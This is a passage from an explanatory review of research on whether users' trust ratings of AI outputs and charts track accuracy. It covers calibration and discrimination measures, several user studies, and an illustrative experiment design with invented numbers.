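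Trust ratings do not simply follow accuracy. *How users adjust trust in automation* found that wrong advice lowered trust more than right advice raised it. Suppose each right answer adds 1 point to a user's trust and each wrong one removes 3. After 100 answers, trust will have risen by 20 points in a system that is right 80 per cent of the time and fallen by 20 points in one that is right 70 per cent of the time, even though neither system's accuracy has changed.

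In the same experiment, right advice raised trust less when people were good at the task, and wrong advice lowered it less when the final result did not suffer. Two people could therefore see the same advice and rate the system differently. The first effect is reasonable, since an expert gains less from right advice than a novice does. Forgiving a wrong answer because it did no harm is riskier, since the next wrong answer might do harm.

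The skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues compared individual ratings directly with the AI's performance. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases, and the AI's accuracy varied between the sets. For each case, participants saw an image, the AI's melanoma score, a reliability score for how familiar that kind of image was to the AI, and a map of the areas that had influenced the AI. They rated trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy on scales from 0 to 100. A bonus of £1.50 for the top 10 per cent encouraged them to estimate accuracy carefully.

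People's combined ratings of trust and trustworthiness averaged 70, and their accuracy estimates averaged 72. Both were close to the AI's average accuracy on the cases people saw. But Ventura and colleagues warn that this may be a coincidence, because accuracy did not consistently explain the ratings better than other performance measures did.

The set of cases people saw explained 6.4 per cent of the variation in their trust ratings and, on average, 30.6 per cent of the variation in the gap between those ratings and the AI's performance. Ventura's team take the larger figure as a sign that participants noticed differences in the AI's quality, but the gap would differ between sets even if nobody had noticed any. If everyone rated their trust at 70, the gap would be 20 points for a set with 50 per cent accuracy and zero for a set with 70 per cent. The set would then explain all the variation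 in the gaps, even though nobody's trust had responded to accuracy. The 6.4 per cent is better evidence that people responded to the cases, but it does not show that they responded to accuracy in particular.

Calibration among Ventura's participants also did not improve over the 15 cases. This is not very surprising, because they never learned the correct diagnoses. They had to infer the AI's quality from the image and the scores, after a short introduction to the warning signs of skin cancer, whereas Yang's participants found out after every leaf whether the classifier had been right.

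Participants who were warned about the AI's limitations unexpectedly reported more trust in it than those who received the least information, with an average of about 73 compared with 67. Before they began, the warned participants saw that a slight rotation, blur or change in brightness could alter the AI's prediction for the same lesion. Perhaps openness about weaknesses made the system seem more trustworthy, though these participants also saw examples of the AI's predictions that the other group did not. Whether the higher ratings were better calibrated depended on which measure of the AI's performance they were compared with.

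People may also give an AI little credit for good work when a human is involved. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a university timetable with a simulated human adviser. Some advisers overlooked an invalid course, and in some versions an AI then caught the error. Everyone ended up with a valid timetable. Mistakes lowered trust in the adviser, but catching them did not raise trust in the AI.

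Kim and colleagues see a limit to how far visible AI corrections can shift trust. But the AI did its job both when it corrected an error and when it found nothing wrong with a correct timetable, so similar trust ratings in the two cases are not clearly a mistake. Catching an error is stronger evidence of ability, since even a useless checker would flag nothing in a correct timetable. But one correction may be too little evidence to justify much more trust.

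### Whether calibration adds anything to reliance

Benk and Sokol object that researchers distinguish trust calibration from appropriate reliance in theory but measure them in largely the same way. For example, studies have measured both by counting how many times people agree with an AI and follow its predictions. Yang's "appropriate trust" illustrates the problem because it is calculated entirely from decisions to follow or reject advice.

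A critic could go further than Benk and Sokol and conclude that calibration adds nothing to reliance. If researchers already know which advice people accepted and whether it was right, a trust score calculated from the same decisions contains no new information. Guo's framework seems to support this view, because researchers can use it to separate following the AI too often from following it in the wrong cases without collecting trust ratings.

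Trust can help explain people's decisions if researchers measure it separately from those decisions. Suppose that Nadia and Omar use a loan system that is right 80 per cent of the time, and that both accept the same 60 of its 100 recommendations. Nadia expects the system to be right 80 per cent of the time, but her manager requires her to assess 40 applications by hand. Omar can accept as many recommendations as he likes, but thinks the system is right only 60 per cent of the time. Any score based only on their decisions will be the same for both. Showing them the system's test results could change what Omar does, but Nadia already knows how accurate the system is and would need her manager to change the rule.

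Patton's low correlations are consistent with this reply, because they show that ratings and behaviour are not interchangeable. But they do not prove that ratings contain useful information about the causes of behaviour, since a badly designed questionnaire would also correlate weakly with what people do. In *Critical or Compliant?*, by contrast, trust and agreement were highly correlated, so a trust question may add little to a question about whether people agree with the answer.

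To identify Omar's mistake, researchers also need to express his trust in a form they can compare with accuracy. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring trust, reliance and a system's capability on ratio scales, which have a true zero, in a game that people play with a robot. A simpler option is to ask people how often they expect the system to be right. In Ventura's study, these estimates correlated at 0.87 with ratings of trust, so the two questions may capture much the same attitude. Unlike the rating, the estimate can be checked against the system's accuracy, which would show that Omar's 60 per cent is 20 points too low.

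## How a trust scale could be tested as a measure of calibration

To test whether a trust scale measures calibration, researchers need outputs they know to be right or wrong, and statements in the scale they can compare with that knowledge. The visualisation scales contain few such statements.

### Experiences, beliefs and intentions

The five statements in Pandey's scale and the four about charts in Wang's fall into three kinds. Some describe the reader's experience, some express a belief a researcher could check, and some describe what the reader would do.

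| Kind | Pandey and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Is familiar with the topic or data; understands the chart | Finds the chart easy to understand; finds it difficult to use |
| Checkable belief | Believes the chart shows real data | Trusts the data; is sceptical about the information |
| Intention | Would rely on the facts; would feel confident using them to make a decision | None |

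Only the beliefs can be checked directly against the truth. Lena, the reader who believed a clear chart of invented figures, was wrong about the data but right that the chart was easy to understand. Wang and colleagues note that people may misjudge how much they understand, and a comprehension test could show that a reader had misread a chart. But a reader can pass such a test even if the chart's figures are false.

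Statements of intention are harder to score because the right answer depends on the person's alternative to relying on the AI. Suppose an AI's forecasts are right 70 per cent of the time. A novice who would be right 55 per cent of the time alone should agree with "I would rely on this forecast", while an expert who would be right 90 per cent of the time should disagree, even if both know exactly how accurate the forecasts are. Researchers would need two further tests to check whether people do what they said they would and whether doing so was wise.

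Intention statements may also be less sensitive to differences between charts. Wang's team found that average ratings varied little between charts for speculative statements, such as one about taking a chance by making a decision with the chart. The team suggest that people find such hypothetical statements harder to judge.

Even the statements of belief need to be more specific. "I trust this data" can't be marked right or wrong until the researcher specifies what the data should be good for. The "contract" in Jacovi and Miller's account serves this purpose. "I believe the visualization shows real data" is easier to check, but a chart can show real data with a bad model, as in Correll's bar exam experiment. Neither scale includes a statement that the chart's message is correct. For an AI system, the closest equivalent would be "This answer is correct", which a researcher could check for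 every output against an answer key.

### From a chart to an AI's answers

To use these scales for a chatbot, someone could replace "this visualization" with "this answer". The items would still be grammatical, but the scores might follow different patterns.

Language models write fluently whether they are right or wrong, so clarity ratings may be close to the maximum for every answer. Ratings for being easy to understand and easy to use make up half of Wang's score. If a user gives a chatbot's answers the maximum of 6 on both, the lowest possible overall score is (6 + 6 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3.5, the midpoint of the scale, even if the user thinks every answer is false.

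Fluency may also affect beliefs. In an experiment with 81 people, *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) found that readers with no other signals of quality gave fluent hallucinations an average rating of 6.28 and true text an average of 5.78. The difference was not significant, but readers did not rate the true text higher on average.

Readers can also trust a text more without becoming more willing to act on it. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) studied how texts change as AI models pass them to one another. Readers' trust rose from 3.56 for the original to 4.30 for the final version of a cautiously worded scientific text, and from 3.19 to 4.36 for an assertive one. Their intention to use artificial sweeteners, the subject of the texts, did not rise. That intention also depends on taste and habit, so it is a loose measure of reliance, but averaging the trust and intention ratings would have hidden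 the difference between them.

"I trust this data" is an ambiguous scale item for an AI's answer, because "this data" could mean the training data, a document the system retrieved or the numbers in the answer itself. Readers of a chart can at least see the figures, and often a source. In a study with 16 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that ChatGPT provided sources in only 17 of 48 tasks when people used it as they liked. A user may disagree with the item because they don't know what the data are.

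People also see many answers from the same system. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) describes trust as a process in which past interactions shape later judgements, so a rating given after the twentieth answer partly reflects the first nineteen. A single questionnaire at the end can miss most of these changes in trust. In the skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues, the set of cases that participants saw explained 0.2 per cent of the variation in scores on a 30-item trust questionnaire at the end, compared with 6.4 per cent of the variation in ratings of individual predictions. Researchers who want to know whether trust follows the quality of outputs should therefore collect a rating for each output.

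Tests of a trust scale may not need live conversations. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports the same pattern of calibration for fixed hints as for open-ended advice from a language model. In its final trials without feedback, models changed people's beliefs 89 per cent of the time in an experiment where people started with low confidence, and 44 per cent in one where they started with high confidence. A test should therefore record how confident people are before they see the advice.

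### What people think language models know

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest example of how to compare people's judgements with an AI's accuracy. The 301 participants, all in the US, each saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and explanations. They estimated the probability that each answer was correct, instead of giving agreement ratings. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

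Steyvers's team compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, which participants could not see. For a multiple-choice question, confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen letter rather than the other three. For a trivia question, the team asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true".

To measure calibration, they sorted the probabilities into bins of equal width and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

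expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin × |average confidence − accuracy|)

Without bins, overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others. In an invented example, a user sees 100 answers and gives half of them a 90 per cent chance of being right and the other half a 50 per cent chance. In both halves, 70 per cent are right. The user's average confidence is also 70 per cent, so subtracting overall accuracy from it gives a gap of zero. But the user is 20 points too high on one half and 20 points too low on the other, so the expected calibration error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 points.

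The calibration gap, the difference between people's calibration error and the model's, was large for all three models when people saw the models' ordinary explanations. For the multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by being too confident. Those who thought they knew a subject well did no better. For GPT-3.5, calibration error was about 0.29 both for people who rated their expertise above 50 per cent and for those who rated it below.

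The choice of questions may explain some of the over-confidence. The team deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right. A participant who roughly knew a model's usual accuracy would have looked over-confident on these questions.

Discrimination is less open to that objection because it depends on which answers people trust more, not on how much they trust them overall. Steyvers and colleagues measured it with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The discrimination gap is the difference between the model's AUC and people's.

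| Model | Model's AUC | People's AUC | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.162 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 | 0.189 |

The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but the explanations conveyed little of that information to people. All three models are old, so the gaps may differ in size for current systems.

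A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when the model only stated its answer and how sure it was. The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones, as the average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. A trust rating that rose with length would give a wordier system a higher score.

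Wording that expressed uncertainty was more useful. The team simulated a system whose answers were worded as unsure when its internal confidence was low, by keeping only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Both gaps narrowed, but people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know enough to replace it with a better one. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions.

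Better discrimination in people's ratings therefore doesn't guarantee better decisions. A test of a trust scale needs to record both.

### Discrimination on a rating scale

Expected calibration error is calculated from probabilities, so agreement ratings can't be used for it directly. AUC uses only the order of the ratings, so a researcher can calculate it from any trust item if every output has a rating and a known correct answer.

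Suppose a user rates five outputs on a scale of 1 to 6. Three are right, with ratings of 5, 4 and 2, and two are wrong, with ratings of 4 and 1. Pairing each right output with each wrong one gives six pairs. A pair scores 1 if the right output has the higher rating, 0.5 if the ratings are equal, and 0 if the right output has the lower rating.

| | Wrong output rated 4 | Wrong output rated 1 |
|---|---|---|
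| Right output rated 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Right output rated 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Right output rated 2 | 0 | 1 |

The total is 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75. The half-point for ties matters on a short scale. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print gives ties no credit, which makes little difference when people choose from a hundred possible values. On a six-point scale, a user who rated every output 6 because they could not tell the outputs apart would score 0, the same as a user who got every pair the wrong way round.

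Suppose a new interface adds one point to every rating. Ratings of the right outputs rise from 5, 4 and 2 to 6, 5 and 3, and ratings of the wrong ones rise from 4 and 1 to 5 and 2. Mean trust rises from 3.2 to 4.2, but every pair keeps its order, so discrimination is still 0.75. A design team that looked only at the mean would report a large gain in trust, although the user was no better at spotting errors.

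The result changes if ratings reach the top of the scale. On a five-point scale like Pandey's, the output rated 5 could not rise, so the right outputs would be rated 5, 5 and 3 and the wrong ones 5 and 2. That creates another tie between a right and a wrong output, and discrimination falls to 4 out of 6, or 0.67. An interface that pushes all ratings towards the maximum can therefore remove information about which outputs people trust more.

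Researchers should calculate discrimination for each person and then average the results, as Steyvers's team did. Suppose a cautious user rates a right output 3 and a wrong one 2, and a generous user rates them 6 and 5. Each user rates the right output higher, so discrimination is 1 for both. Pooling their ratings lowers it to 0.75, because the cautious user's 3 for a right output is below the generous user's 5 for a wrong one.

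A value of 0.75 is better than chance but too low to filter out most errors without also losing many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that language models' own confidence typically scores 0.70 to 0.85 on this measure for realistic factual questions. In its simulation of a model with a value of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25 to 5 per cent meant discarding 52 per cent of the correct answers. A user who accepted only highly rated outputs would face a similar trade-off.

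### Recording the system and the user together

The testbed in *CRiDiT* collects some of the necessary data. It is a chatbot that logs estimates of the system's trustworthiness and the user's trust, both from 0 to 1, at every step. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, which produced 144 logged steps. Participants accepted or rejected each answer and rated its reliability and predictability, their own confidence and how critical the task was. A hidden observer sometimes added instructions to a prompt to introduce a flaw or correct one.

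Users often did not react to the flaws. The system's estimated trustworthiness fell on 25 occasions, and on 16 of them the user's estimated trust did not change.

These results don't show that users were badly calibrated, because the testbed did not measure the system's trustworthiness. The observer judged how serious each flaw was and entered a number. The starting value, 0.925, came from the model's score on a general knowledge benchmark, while users' initial trust averaged 0.658. The testbed therefore labelled all 15 sessions as under-trust before anyone had asked a question.

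A test of a scale should also compare each trust rating with the output that the person was rating. In one legal session, a flaw lowered the system's score to 0.492 while the user's trust was 0.876, and the log recorded a large over-trust gap of 0.384. But the user had not yet seen the flawed answer. After they saw and rated it, their trust fell to 0.650.

The estimate of the user's trust also mixes attitude with behaviour. Accepting or rejecting answers has an effective weight of about 85 per cent, and the ratings only 15 per cent. That may be reasonable for a system that decides when to show a warning, but a researcher cannot use the combined number to test whether ratings predict acceptance. Participants could also see both estimates on screen, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match. *CRiDiT* acknowledges most of these limits and proposes tasks in which the quality of the options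 is known independently.

An experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* already includes such tasks. 308 people in the US each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, using answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. For each question, participants gave their own answer and rated from 1 to 7 whether Theta had offered a good justification.

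| Shown with the answer | Justification rating, right answer | Justification rating, wrong answer | Agreed with right answer | Agreed with wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.58 | 2.81 | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 5.52 | 5.51 | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 4.45 | 3.90 | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 5.99 | 5.44 | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Adding an explanation raised the justification rating by almost 3 points, whether or not the answer was right. Without sources, correctness made almost no difference to the rating. With sources, right answers scored about half a point higher than wrong ones, and people agreed with them slightly more often. The sources were mostly accurate, so people who opened them could find errors in the answers, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened any.

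This experiment isn't a fair test of a trust scale. A wrong answer can come with a plausible justification, so a high rating was not necessarily a mistake. Most people in a pilot study had also got the questions wrong, which made the wrong answers seem more likely than the right ones. But the experiment shows that the necessary design is practical, and that ratings on an item can depend strongly on presentation and hardly at all on accuracy.

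### An experiment that crosses accuracy with presentation

The following design is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Each participant reviews 40 old loan applications whose outcomes the researchers know. For each one, they first decide alone and say how confident they are. They then see an AI's recommendation, rate it on every item of the scale, estimate the probability that it is right, and make a final decision. They earn a bonus for each correct decision, so they have something at stake.

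For half the participants, the AI is right on 32 of the 40 applications, and for the other half on 24. Comparing these two groups is a version of Jacovi and Miller's test of warranted trust. Within each group, half of the right recommendations and half of the wrong ones have a plain layout. The others have a polished layout with a logo, a colourful chart and a confident tone, which are trust junk because they don't help anyone judge the recommendation.

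The wrong recommendations must contain errors that participants can find, such as an income that doesn't match the payslip. Otherwise no questionnaire could pass the test. Participants' probability estimates help check whether they could find the errors. If the estimates have an AUC of 0.75 and the clarity ratings 0.52, participants noticed something about accuracy that the clarity item didn't record. If both are 0.52, participants could not spot the errors, and the experiment provides little evidence about the scale.

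Another group should make the same decisions without rating anything, in case filling in the questionnaire makes people more careful. The researchers would also need to repeat the factor analysis, because they would have changed the items' wording and subject. The dimensions may merge, as trust and trustworthiness almost did in Ventura's study, where they correlated at 0.93.

The next table shows average ratings, from 1 to 6, for three imaginary dimensions. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that everyone gives exactly these ratings.

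| Recommendation | Tracks accuracy | Tracks presentation | Tracks both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, plain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Right, polished | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong, plain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong, polished | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Discrimination (AUC) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Mean rating, AI right 80% of the time | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Mean rating, AI right 60% of the time | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

An overall mean score can be insensitive to changes in accuracy. A fall in accuracy from 80 to 60 per cent lowers the mean by only 0.4 points for the dimension that follows accuracy perfectly, and by 0.2 for the dimension that tracks both accuracy and polish. Making every recommendation polished rather than plain would raise the latter mean by a full point. On that dimension, a polished system that is right 60 per cent of the time would score 4.6, higher than the 3.8 for a plain system that is right 80 per cent of the time.

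One objection is that presentation can be a fair cue to correctness outside the laboratory, where careful presentation and careful work are linked, and the design deliberately breaks that link. Telling participants that a computer assigned the layouts at random would make the test fairer. If they still rated polished outputs as more correct, they could no longer defend polish as evidence of correctness.

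### What an evaluator could report

If a dimension tracked accuracy and not presentation, an evaluator could report that users' ratings distinguished right recommendations from wrong ones on this task, and could compare how well they did so with two interfaces. This would be good evidence of warranted trust, but not of calibration. To measure calibration, the evaluator would need the probability estimates to calculate the expected calibration error.

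A dimension whose scores changed only with presentation would still be useful to a designer. The evaluator could report that users found one layout clearer or more appealing, but should not describe a higher score as better calibrated trust. This result would be expected and acceptable for experience items such as "easy to understand", because people would be describing the layout correctly. It would be more serious for "I trust this data" or "This answer is correct".

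If a dimension tracked both correctness and presentation, the evaluator could use it to compare outputs or systems only when the presentation was the same. In the table, a recommendation rated 4 on this dimension can be right with a plain layout or wrong with a polished one. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, 16 of the 20 recommendations rated 4 are right, compared with 12 of 20 if it is right 60 per cent of the time. An evaluator who learned from the first system that a 4 means an 80 per cent chance of being right would overestimate that chance by 20 percentage points for the second.

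The four kinds of recommendation also need separate averages, because some ways of presenting an answer help people judge whether it is right. In the Theta experiment, adding sources to answers that had no explanation raised the justification rating by 1.87 points when the answer was right and by 1.09 when it was wrong, so sources affected the rating partly by helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. An evaluator who saw only that sources raised ratings might conclude that they merely made answers look better.

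Researchers can then use the decisions to check whether the ratings matter in practice. Suppose the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, participants accept only the recommendations they rate 4 or higher, and rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right decision. If participants use the dimension that tracks accuracy, they get all 40 decisions right. If they use the one that tracks both accuracy and presentation, they accept the four polished errors and get 36 right. If they use the one that tracks presentation alone, they get 20 right, the score expected by chance.

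Real participants may act less consistently on their ratings. The evaluator could use the first and final decisions to calculate reliance loss and discrimination loss, then check whether people whose ratings discriminate better have a lower discrimination loss. If they do, the evaluator could report that the dimension predicts appropriate reliance on this kind of task. If people's ratings discriminate but their decisions do not, the evaluator could conclude only that users noticed the errors, not that they avoided them.
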